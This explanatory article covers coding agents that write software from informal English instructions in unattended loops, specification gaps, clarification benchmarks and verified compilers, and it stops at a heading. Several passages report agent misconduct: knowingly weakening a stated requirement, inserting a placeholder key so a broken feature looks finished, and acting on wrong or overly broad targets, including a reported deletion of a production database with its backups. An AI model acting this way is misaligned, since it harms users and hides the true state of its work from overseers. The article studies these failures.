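# Generating Code from High-Level Specifications, and How Errors Spread in Unattended Development Pipelines

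## From a written instruction to committed code

Code generation is the use of one computer program to write another. Today, a person writes a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, in a few sentences of ordinary language, and a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text) writes the program. A formal specification uses a language with exact rules of meaning, as in mathematics. Most of what people type to a language model is informal.

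The model increasingly works as a coding agent, which reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift from short, self-contained chats to whole tasks that an agent works on alone for minutes or hours. Some programmers run the agent in a loop that supplies the next task as soon as the last one ends, all night if necessary. A short instruction leaves most of the decisions in a program open. The agent makes these decisions, sometimes wrongly, and every later task builds on the resulting code. How far an error spreads depends on the steps between the instruction and the finished software, and on which of those steps a person checks.

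### High-level and low-level

"High-level" and "low-level" compare two descriptions of the same operation. Take an online shop that has to add a delivery charge to a bill:

```
English:   Add the delivery charge to the total.

Python:    total = total + delivery

Machine:   mov eax, [total]
           add eax, [delivery]
           mov [total], eax
```

The machine instructions copy the total from memory into a small store inside the processor, named eax, add the delivery charge to it, and copy the result back. People write the instructions in this abbreviated form, but the processor itself works from numbers. A real Python system executes many more instructions for that line, and these three are only the core of the operation. The programming language Python is high-level compared with the machine instructions but low-level compared with the English.

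Each step down settles something that the level above left open. The Python line sets no limit on the total, but the machine instructions store it in eax, which holds 32 bits, so a signed total in cents cannot exceed about $21 million. Similarly, the English sentence does not cover orders that qualify for free delivery, and the Python line adds the charge to every order. Fixed rules can settle questions like how to store a number, but until recently a human programmer settled questions like when to charge for delivery.

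### "Automatic programming"

The phrase "automatic programming" dates from the 1940s, when it meant automating the punching of the paper tape that fed instructions to early computers. Mildred Koss, who programmed an early commercial computer called UNIVAC, remembered the tedium of breaking a process into single instructions, assigning each item its place in memory, and managing input and output. After writing enough mathematical routines and sorting programs this way, Koss and her colleagues began to ask how they could reuse tested code and have the machine help. That effort led to compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. IBM's Fortran, released in 1957, let scientists write formulas much as they look on paper, and "automatic programming" came to mean this sort of translation. Today, writing Fortran is simply called programming.

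In a 1985 essay on the software that an American missile-defense program would need, the computer scientist David Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. Automatic programming still requires a programmer, who works at a higher level of abstraction.

The remark applies partly to language models, since English is a higher-level language than Python and someone still has to say what the program should do. But the definition of Fortran fixes what a Fortran program means, so a compiler's output is either faithful to that meaning or not, and researchers have proved some compilers faithful. English has no such definition, so a language model has to supply what an instruction leaves out, and two runs on the same instruction can produce different programs. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy,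 a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working that accepts this, in which developers describe what they want, take the code without reading it closely, and judge it by whether it seems to work. Later that year Collins Dictionary named the term its word of the year.

### One turn of the loop

*Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) is a practitioner's account of a development loop that its users call the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. A short script starts an agent on one small task, waits for it to finish, and starts a fresh agent on the next. One of Osmani's sample tasks is to add a navigation bar to a website, with links to Home, About and Contact and the current page's link in blue.

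The turn begins with the task list, a file that describes each task, states the conditions for accepting it, and marks whether it is done. The script picks an unfinished task and passes it to the agent with some guidelines and relevant files. The agent then inspects the repository, which contains the project's files and the history of changes to them, kept by a version control system, usually Git. For the navigation bar, the agent would find the files that draw the top of each page, read how the existing site works, and edit or add files accordingly.

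The next step is the build, in which tools turn the source text into something that can run. A type checker can catch some errors at this point, such as a number where the code needs text. The agent then runs the tests, which are small programs that each run one part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Here, a test might load the About page and check that the About link is blue. If a test fails, the agent receives the error message, edits the code and tries again. Osmani allows for a loop that stops retrying after a set number of attempts, leaves the task marked as failing and moves on.

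Once the checks pass, the agent makes a commit, which records a set of changes and a short message so that anyone can later inspect or reverse the changes. In Osmani's basic loop, the commit goes straight into the codebase. Teams commonly add a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to be checked and reviewed before it joins the shared code. Opening a pull request usually starts continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests every proposed change. Because the service runs on a separate machine, it exposes changes that worked only because of a stray file on the agent's machine. Agents now open enough pull requests for *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) to study those that agents authored independently on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories.

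Merging the pull request adds the change to the shared code, and everyone else's work then builds on it. A release, which may come minutes or months after the merge, delivers a version of the shared code to its users.

These loops vary in how they end and where their tasks come from. In Osmani's shortest sample script, the loop stops when the agent's own output contains an agreed phrase meaning that everything is complete. Fuller versions also run the tests and limit the number of turns. Osmani recommends starting from a clear written specification, possibly with a model's help on the unusual cases, and then converting it into the task list. In an open-source system called Compound Product, a model reads daily reports and identifies what to build, a planning stage writes the requirements and tasks, and then a coding agent starts work. In such a system, several automated steps may separate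 the last text a human wrote from the task the coding agent receives.

### What carries over to the next turn

At the end of each turn the script discards the agent's context, the text that the model can take into account at one time. That text includes the whole conversation so far: the instructions, the files the agent read, the error messages, and its reasoning about what to do. The next agent starts without any of it. What it can consult is on disk, and Osmani lists four such records:

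- the repository itself, with its commits and their messages
- a progress log of what each turn attempted and whether it passed
- the task list, with finished tasks marked
- a file of notes, usually named AGENTS.md, on the project's conventions and known traps

The context is reset because its size is limited, and a model building a large feature in one session can drift or lose details. Osmani credits the fresh start with cleaner code and fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This is a practitioner's judgment without measurements behind it, though the reasoning is plausible enough.

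The reset also has a drawback that Osmani does not dwell on. Suppose a task can be read two ways, and the agent chooses one because a comment in an old file seems to favor it. The choice stays in the code, but the reasoning is lost with the conversation unless the agent recorded it in a commit message or a note. The next agent finds working code with passing tests and no sign that the choice was a guess.

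Notes can repair some of this. In Osmani's example, an agent uses an outdated address to fetch user data. A person stops the loop and adds the new address to AGENTS.md, and later agents avoid the old one. Agents can also write such notes themselves, and Osmani expects that over dozens of turns they stop repeating their mistakes. But a false note arguably does more damage than a false line of code, because every later agent that loads the file receives it as guidance. Even an accurate note may go unread, since some tools do not load the progress log unless the user changes the prompt.

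### Degrees of attendance

The loop runs the same steps whether or not anyone is watching, so the people who set it up have to decide where it stops for approval. They have roughly four choices.

A person can approve each edit, with the agent stopping before it changes a file or runs a command. Few changes go unseen this way, but the agent gets little done while the person is away. A person can instead approve each pull request. The agent edits, tests and commits alone, perhaps for hours, and somebody reads the finished set of changes before the merge. Or a person can approve only each release. Changes then merge once they pass automatic checks, and by the time anyone reviews them, later changes may already depend on earlier ones. A person can also approve nothing and find out what the agent built by using it. Vibe coding is close to this.

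A run of any length is unattended, in the strict sense, when no person examines the work between the instruction and the merge or release. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run in which Google's model looked for slow code in the company's own framework for building agents. The framework has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 source files, with nearly 17,000 tests. Nobody steered the model during the night, but engineers reviewed its proposed optimizations afterwards, shipping two and rejecting four. The two they shipped cut the time to prepare long sessions in memory by about 40% and made the package's first import 21% faster. By the strict definition this run was attended, because the engineers reviewed the changes before shipping any. Without that review, only automatic checks could have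 kept the four rejected changes out of the shared code.

### How much runs unattended now

Nobody has a good overall figure for how much of this work has been automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI research, where the available data come mostly from benchmarks of model capabilities and may not reflect how much work people have automated. The paper proposes metrics to fill the gap, including some for whether human oversight keeps up.

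The most widely circulated figures measure how much code AI writes or helps write. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports both figures and adds that Google's code was subject to engineers' approval. These figures don't measure human review, since a person could still read every pull request at a company where AI generated all the code.

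OpenAI's figures on its own research staff are more directly relevant. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that as of mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Even if every researcher had spent the whole day watching one agent, about two-thirds of that running time would have gone unwatched. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

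By October agents were managing more of the work alone, according to OpenAI's follow-up report in November, whose figures EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) relays:

| Task | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, 13% in March |
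| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25%, August 1 to October 18 |

The rise is steep, and the rates also vary widely by kind of task. An agent that can safely be left to watch a training run may need help, or fail, three times out of four when it writes serving code. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the increase since March may not be purely an increase in ability. Nor do these percentages show how often the work was fully unattended, because "without intervention" means only that nobody had to step in while the agent worked. Somebody may still have read the result before it was merged.

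Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more conservative. It reports that Google saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Engineers also had to approve the AI-written code in Pichai's figure, so fully unattended changes are probably a small share of the total at Google. There seems to be no comparable count for people who run overnight loops on their own projects, where no rule requires approval.

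## What an informal instruction leaves undecided

When nobody reads the finished code, every decision that the instruction left open stays the way the agent made it. Most of these decisions, such as variable names, are harmless. Thinking in terms of sets of programs helps identify the ones that are not.

The set of programs that satisfy an instruction is rarely the same as the set the requester would accept. The specification gap is the difference between these two sets. The dangerous programs are those that satisfy the instruction but that the requester would reject. If an agent writes one of these, comparing it with the instruction will not reveal the error, because the program does what the instruction says.

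Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls what an informal instruction leaves undecided the "intent gap" and points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Users often haven't decided which programs they would accept, because few people think about details such as leap years until a program gets one wrong. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) notes that even a formal specification may capture only part of the user's intent, so that many different programs satisfy it.

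*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving a specification to two engineers, or to two independent language models, and comparing how the resulting programs behave. If the programs behave differently, the specification left something undecided. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specification is complete, because two models trained on similar code may fill a gap in the same wrong way.

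### Four ways to get the wrong program

An instruction is ambiguous when its words have more than one reasonable reading. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) give the example of a database query about "countries in the Middle East", where different people would include different countries.

An omission is a rule or value that the program needs and the instruction never gives. One query, for example, counts "quick pit stops" without saying how many seconds count as quick. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) treats every incomplete problem as ambiguous too, which makes sense because several different programs can also fit an instruction with a missing rule. The distinction is still useful in practice because a careful reader can notice an ambiguous word more easily than a missing rule, which nothing in the text marks.

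A specification can also be clear but wrong, and then the more faithfully the agent follows it, the worse the result. The creator of whenwords, a small software library, published it as a text specification and a set of tests, with no code. According to *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026), a contributor noticed that the text required rounding up in several situations where three of the tests required rounding down, so the text, the tests, or both had to be wrong.

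Finally, a program can be wrong even when its specification is right. Columbia University's DAPLab describes a shop that offers 10% off any order over $40. The agent instead takes 10% off each item that costs over $40, so a customer who buys three $20 items pays $60 instead of $54. Strictly speaking, this isn't a specification gap, because the program violates the instruction. A better instruction might not have helped, but checking the program against the existing one would have caught the error.

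As of November 2025, the lab had built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. Some affect the visible application, where layouts don't match the request and lists or shopping carts don't keep their state correctly. Others involve rules like the discount, the database, connections to outside services, and security. The remaining three are duplicating code, losing track of a growing codebase, and hiding errors from the user. The lab published no count for each pattern and the tools are a year old, so the list is more useful for knowing which failures to look for than for estimating how often they happen.

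An agent can also interpret a clear requirement correctly and then justify not following it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls this "specification satisficing". In the paper's main example, the agent has to extend a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. When some fields fail to convert, a method called `refine` must repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that already converted. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It then chose a simpler merge that could overwrite good fields, and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests.

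Wang and Zhang found that agents excuse themselves from a requirement in four ways: they reinterpret it, assume that some of the cases it covers will never arise, settle for a weaker version, or decide that it conflicts with another requirement. When the researchers had agents report such choices on 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, reported at least one in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided.

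### Deleting the inactive accounts

Suppose that the task list contains one sentence: "Delete accounts that have been inactive for a year." It sounds complete. Before an agent can write the program, though, somebody or something has to decide:

- what counts as activity: logging in, certainly, but perhaps also paying a bill, or letting another program use the account
- what to do with an account that nobody has used yet
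- whether to spare paying customers
- whether any accounts are under a legal hold, a duty to keep records because of a lawsuit or investigation
- whether a year means 365 days or the same date last year, and in which time zone the day ends
- whether deletion is permanent, or the owner can restore the account for a while
- what happens to invoices, and to documents the owner shared with others
- whether to warn the owners first
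- whether the program runs once or every night.

Here are two programs that obey the sentence. Both assume that the database stores a date in 1970 for anything that has never happened.

```python
# Program A
for account in accounts:
    if account.last_login < one_year_ago:
        account.erase()
```

```python
# Program B
for account in accounts:
    last_used = max(account.created, account.last_login,
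                    account.last_payment, account.last_api_call)
    if (last_used < one_year_ago
            and not account.is_paying
            and not account.on_legal_hold):
        account.deactivate(erase_after_days=30)
```

Suppose a photographer pays for online storage and has a backup program that uploads new pictures every night, but last logged in on the website fourteen months ago. Program A erases the photographer's account and pictures. It also erases an account that an employer set up this morning for a new employee, because the last login is recorded as 1970. Program B leaves both accounts alone, and if it switches off the wrong account, the owner has 30 days to complain.

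Program A is the more literal of the two, and an agent might well write it first if the database already records the last login. Both programs would pass a simple test with one account untouched for two years and another that somebody logged in to yesterday.

Program B's mistakes are easier to undo, but it can also be wrong. If the company has promised to erase personal data after a year, Program B breaks that promise by keeping the data for an extra 30 days. The instruction doesn't specify which program the requester wants, and a requester who has never thought about backup programs may not know.

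### Dijkstra's case against programming in English

In the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short essay against proposals to build machines that people could instruct in their native languages. His objection to English was more or less that a sentence can sound complete when it isn't. Agents now produce working software from natural-language instructions, so we can check the essay's premises one at a time.

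Dijkstra begins with the effort that communication takes. A person and a machine have to cooperate across the interface as well as divide the work between them, so changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. A machine that does far more may therefore still not make the person's life easier.

The best test of this is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 in total. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every acceptance test in 6% of the tasks when the model had only the client's incomplete first request and the supplied files, and in 75% when it had the complete written requirements. The 6% probably understates how well guessing works, since the tests need details, such as how to start the program, that a client might have let the freelancer choose. Even so, somebody has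 to supply most of the missing details, and writing in English doesn't remove that work. But nobody had to write code to reach 75%. Dijkstra was right that the work of saying what you want remains, but these figures don't show that the total amount of work has gone up.

Dijkstra also argues from history that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that modern mathematics took off only with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. This supports the value of formal notation, but it doesn't show that the person who states the problem has to use it, since a coding agent can take instructions in ordinary language and write the Python.

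Dijkstra also predicted that if people had only ever had their native tongues for instructing computers, they would have needed perhaps a few thousand years to work their way to a usable formal system, and suspected that machines which understood English would be as hard to make as to use. As a forecast about the machines, this was badly off. The thought experiment itself remains untested, since today's models learned from decades of code in formal languages. (There is also a remark about people losing command of their own languages, which is closer to a grumble than a premise.)

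The central premise is that formal texts need to satisfy only a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude all sorts of nonsense. The "naturalness" of ordinary language, by contrast, is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". The sentence about inactive accounts is a good example of such a statement.

The best reply is probably Vivek Haldar's blog post *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*. Haldar accepts the case for formal notation in software such as compilers and operating systems, but argues that most business software has no fixed notion of correctness and that its specifications were always in natural language. Product managers wrote them, programmers interpreted them, and the two groups went back and forth until they could all accept what the application did. Now the English instructions go to an agent instead of a programmer, and the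 back-and-forth is faster.

This is convincing as long as somebody does go back and forth. In an unattended loop, nobody does until at least the next morning, and some programs can do damage before then. For example, the owner of Program A learns what "inactive" should have meant only after the pictures are gone.

Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) restates the objection for coding agents, arguing that people who hope to generate code purely from specification documents wrongly assume the documents are simpler than the code. That seems too strong, since *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* worked from a specification of only 926 words. A document that short works because the model has already learned what programs of that kind usually do. The writer needs to settle only the points where the usual answer is wrong, but has to know which points those are.

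The part of Dijkstra's case that still holds is his worry about undetected mistakes. He counted it as real progress that high-level programming languages turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. Writing instructions in English loses some of that progress. Python stops with an error when it reaches an undefined name, but an English instruction that never defines "inactive" still produces a program that runs.

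### Why a person asks and an agent guesses

A programmer given the sentence about accounts would probably ask what it meant, because asking takes a minute and the programmer will still be around when customers complain. An agent running unattended overnight has nobody to ask, and the loop that runs it has no step for pausing until someone answers.

The way developers train and test models may strengthen the habit of guessing. Trinh and colleagues observe that the usual coding benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that happens to guess a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that asks. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, similarly argue that rewarding models for completing tasks encourages a bias toward action.

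In Columbia DAPLab's journal application, the agent needed a key, a sort of password, for an outside service that would summarize diary entries. It put in a placeholder instead of asking for one. Every request to the service failed, but the feature looked finished because the user saw a canned summary beginning "Today was a good day".

Many gaps also become apparent only once the work has started. Trinh and colleagues planted gaps in a set of database tasks and gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.6. Its questions uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A person who is available only at the start of a run will therefore miss most of the questions worth answering.

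### Whether agents notice what is missing

Researchers have tested this mostly by removing information from good task descriptions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 500 well-described problems from public software projects with less detail. Agents received either version and could question a simulated user who had the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague descriptions when told neutrally that it could, and 18% when told that asking was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording, while Llama 3.1 70B, when given the strongest encouragement, asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the complete descriptions.

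The models tested, which are now old, were much better at using answers than at detecting when they needed to ask for them. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems from vague descriptions as from full ones.

*HiL-Bench* tested newer models in April 2026. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous requests and contradictions. Agents could use a tool to question a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

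| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The steep drop in success is partly a result of the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing, and a single unresolved gap in the instructions is enough to fail a task. An agent that caught each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently, would catch all four only 41% of the time. It is more telling that no model's questions uncovered more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks. However, training a mid-sized model with rewards for well-aimed questions improved both its questions and its success rate.

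A wrong guess in those experiments results in a failed test, but in operations work it can destroy a database. Ji and colleagues wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways that varied how clear the intended action, its target and the possible damage were. They ran five combinations of agent and model on these tasks in sealed containers, with nobody confirming each command.

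In the runs where an agent acted, it acted on the wrong thing or did more than it should in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of the actions were right and went no further than necessary, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%). The study used smaller models like Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may well do better, but the failure also occurs outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues cite reports that in 2026 an agent working on a test environment deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups.

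How often an agent asks depends partly on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex tool and in 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking an explicit option, though they didn't test this separately.

The most recent models do fairly well when they are told to ask questions first. On *SWE-Clar*, from October 2026, each agent had to question a simulated client before starting work. GPT-6 Astra then delivered 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. These results don't show whether the models would have asked questions without being told to.

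### Settling more before the code exists

The most obvious remedy is for the agent to ask questions while the person is still there, and there is good evidence that this works. On *SWE-Clar*, a round of questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 6% to 49%, which closed 62% of the gap to its result with complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash rose from 5% to 39%. The clients answering the questions were unusually helpful, however, because a second model checked every reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. Some requirements also emerge late. In the real conversations between clients and freelancers behind the tasks, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. Letting the agent explore the code and data before it asks should help.

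Another remedy needs no person. Just before the agent writes code, Wang and Zhang send it a message that appears to come from the people who wrote the task and asks for advice on where the description might need to change. The agent lists the requirements it was planning to handle differently and gives its reasons. A second message then tells the agent that the first did not come from those people, that the task is unchanged, and that it should check each choice against the description. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on the 113 long tasks from 44% to 50%, averaged over four runs. In a single-run comparison, asking the same question without the advisor role brought no gain, and telling the agent to review its plan for mistakes brought almost none.

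Results varied by about three points from run to run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The method can also only compare the agent's choices with the text. It might stop an agent from explaining away a rule about legal holds, but it can't help if the text never mentions them.

Spec-driven development goes further and makes a written specification the starting point for all the code. In GitHub's Spec Kit, as *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes it, the agent expands a short prompt into a detailed specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and only then writes code. A person is supposed to review each document before the next step. Amazon's Kiro has similar stages for requirements, design and tasks. For the inactive accounts, the specification might contain the line "An account is inactive if its last login was more than 365 days ago", and anyone who knows about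 the backup programs could object before the agent writes any code.

Kiro's *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering* advertises automated checks that find contradictions and gaps in the requirements before coding starts. Software can reasonably look for contradictions, since both conflicting statements are in the text. Gaps are harder, because software can flag an undefined term but can't determine what the requester would have said.

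*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, 2026) is the broadest independent study of the practice. It draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for it, and on Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories. Most of the practitioners found that agents worked more reliably from specifications, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit wrote after months of use, "We couldn't prove it improved the code", and reported that runs from specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill by) and took about twice as long.

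Some of the benefit may come from reviewing the agent's draft, since several people said that correcting it showed them what they had not yet decided. If so, any habit of planning before delegating might work as well, and the benefit disappears when nobody reads the draft. Most of the tool users read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can enter all three. If the agent mistakenly defined "inactive" by last login, for example, the tests would appear to confirm that definition.

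Specifications also go out of date. If a later change sets sessions to expire after 60 minutes but the specification still lists 30, the next agent to read it will work from the wrong value. In the public repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. This figure overstates the neglect, because some tools deliberately archive finished specifications and moving a file hides its earlier history.

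Longer specifications did not consistently lead to better programs in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), which compared specifications of about 1,597 lines from Kiro and 193 lines from Google's Gemini. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites the software engineer Birgitta Böckeler's observation that results vary from run to run even with precise specifications. Tying specifications more closely to the existing code helps a little. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) had agents look up evidence in the repository at every stage, and the quality of the results rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, as judged by a language model.

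Persistent instruction files, such as the AGENTS.md file that carries notes from one turn of the loop to the next, did not clearly help coding agents produce correct code in two studies. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with and without such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance. Model-written files lowered it slightly and raised costs by more than 20% on average. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, though the study could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 percentage points.

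The files may still help with specification gaps. For their new set of 138 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite every description to spell out the expected behavior, which left little for a file to add. They also found that agents follow the instructions in these files. A line such as "Never erase customer data permanently; deactivate the account first" could therefore turn Program A into something closer to Program B, but neither study tested vague requests of that sort. Somebody would also have to think of writing the line. An earlier analysis of 2,303 such files, cited in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026), found that they mostly cover what the software should do and rarely state requirements like security or speed.

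## Formal specifications, compilers and proofs

A compiler, unlike a coding agent, starts from a text whose meaning is fixed, and almost nobody reads the machine instructions it produces. It makes many decisions on its own, such as which values to keep inside the processor and which of two independent steps to run first. These decisions need no approval because the programming language's definition specifies which results are acceptable.

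### What a compiler has to preserve

In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy defines this precisely for a source program S and the compiled program C. The definition starts from a program's observable behavior, which includes its input and output and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" (for example, by reading past the end of an array).

The simplest requirement, that S and C have exactly the same behaviors, is too strict. Suppose a program in the language C adds the results of two functions, `f() + g()`, where `f` prints "A" and `g` prints "B". The language doesn't fix which function runs first, so the source program may print AB or BA. A compiler can pick one order and produce a program that always prints AB, but it can't produce one that prints AA.

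Computer scientists call the looser relation refinement. Provided that S can't go wrong, everything C might do is something S might have done. If S ⇓ B means that program S can run with behavior B, then in symbols:

```
S safe  ⇒  ∀B (C ⇓ B  ⇒  S ⇓ B)
```

Here ⇒ means "implies" and ∀B means "for every behavior B". The condition that S is safe gives the compiler some freedom when S is unsafe. For instance, the compiler may drop a division by zero whose result the program never uses, so C runs to the end where S would have crashed.

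Refinement is transitive, so a compiler can translate in many small steps and its developers can prove each step correct separately. It also preserves whatever someone has proved about the source. If every behavior of S keeps a valve closed above a certain pressure, so does every behavior of C.

The sentence "Delete accounts that have been inactive for a year" does not specify exactly which behaviors are allowed, so a coding agent's program has nothing to refine until somebody writes a formal specification. Refinement also does not correct errors in the source program. Program A erases the photographer's pictures, and a perfect compiler would produce machine code that erases them too.

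### CompCert and what its proof leaves out

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C, and its developers proved that it preserves behavior in this sense. The version that Leroy describes translates programs in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. The proof is written in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, or software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the theorem applies whenever the compiler produces code without reporting an error. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so the developers still need ordinary testing to show that CompCert is useful.

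Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random C program, and a test script then compiles it with several compilers and compares the output of the compiled programs. Csmith avoids programs that the C standard leaves open to more than one reading, so if two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. By contrast, two agents that build different programs from the same English sentence may both be right. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

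CompCert also generated wrong code, but the errors came from parts of the compiler that its proof didn't cover. One test program checked whether −1 is at most a value that is always 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but with CompCert 1.6 it was false. That bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, which prepares the source text for translation. Two more bugs produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor left out the limit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, detected those errors.

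CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no case where it generated wrong code. They found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything a CompCert user still takes on trust, including Coq itself, the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and the assembler. None of the bugs they found was in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the instructions, and came from ordinary causes such as tedious code with no systematic tests.

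Proof can support a whole pipeline that runs unattended. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome produces software for reactor protection systems. Engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks joined by signal lines. The remaining steps are automatic, and the process doesn't allow anyone to intervene. A generator turns the diagram into C, a separate checker compares the two, and CompCert compiles the C code.

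The checker confirms that each block and line in the diagram has an exact counterpart in the code, and that each block runs before the blocks that use its output. It must share no source code with the generator, since a fault in shared code could both cause an error and hide it. Such a pipeline needs about as little human supervision as any in software production. It works because the diagram has an exact meaning, though engineers still have to draw the right diagram.

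### Deriving programs from logic

The idea of specifying what a result must satisfy and having a machine find the program is older than most programming languages. At a summer institute at Cornell in 1957, the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit from mathematical requirements. In 1969 the computer scientist Cordell Green used an automatic theorem prover to write small programs. The prover showed that an output with the required properties exists, and the proof yielded the program.

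Finding the larger of two numbers shows how this works. The specification says of the result M:

```
(M = x or M = y)  and  M ≥ x  and  M ≥ y
```

The only remaining condition is x ≥ y if M is x, or y ≥ x if M is y. At least one of these always holds, so a proof that M exists has to split into two cases, which give the program "if x ≤ y, return y; otherwise, return x".

This approach, called program synthesis, stayed small for several reasons. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and a program with a loop needs a proof by induction, for which the prover has to find the statement to prove. Every operation the program uses needs its own logical rules, which are much easier to write for arithmetic than for a payment service. Somebody also has to write the specification, which in this example is longer than the program.

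Later systems split the work between a generator, which proposes a program, and a verifier, which either accepts it or returns an input on which it fails. The generator uses that input to propose another program. Today's systems work in much the same way, except that the generator is now a language model trained on a large amount of code.

### A model writes the proof and a checker decides

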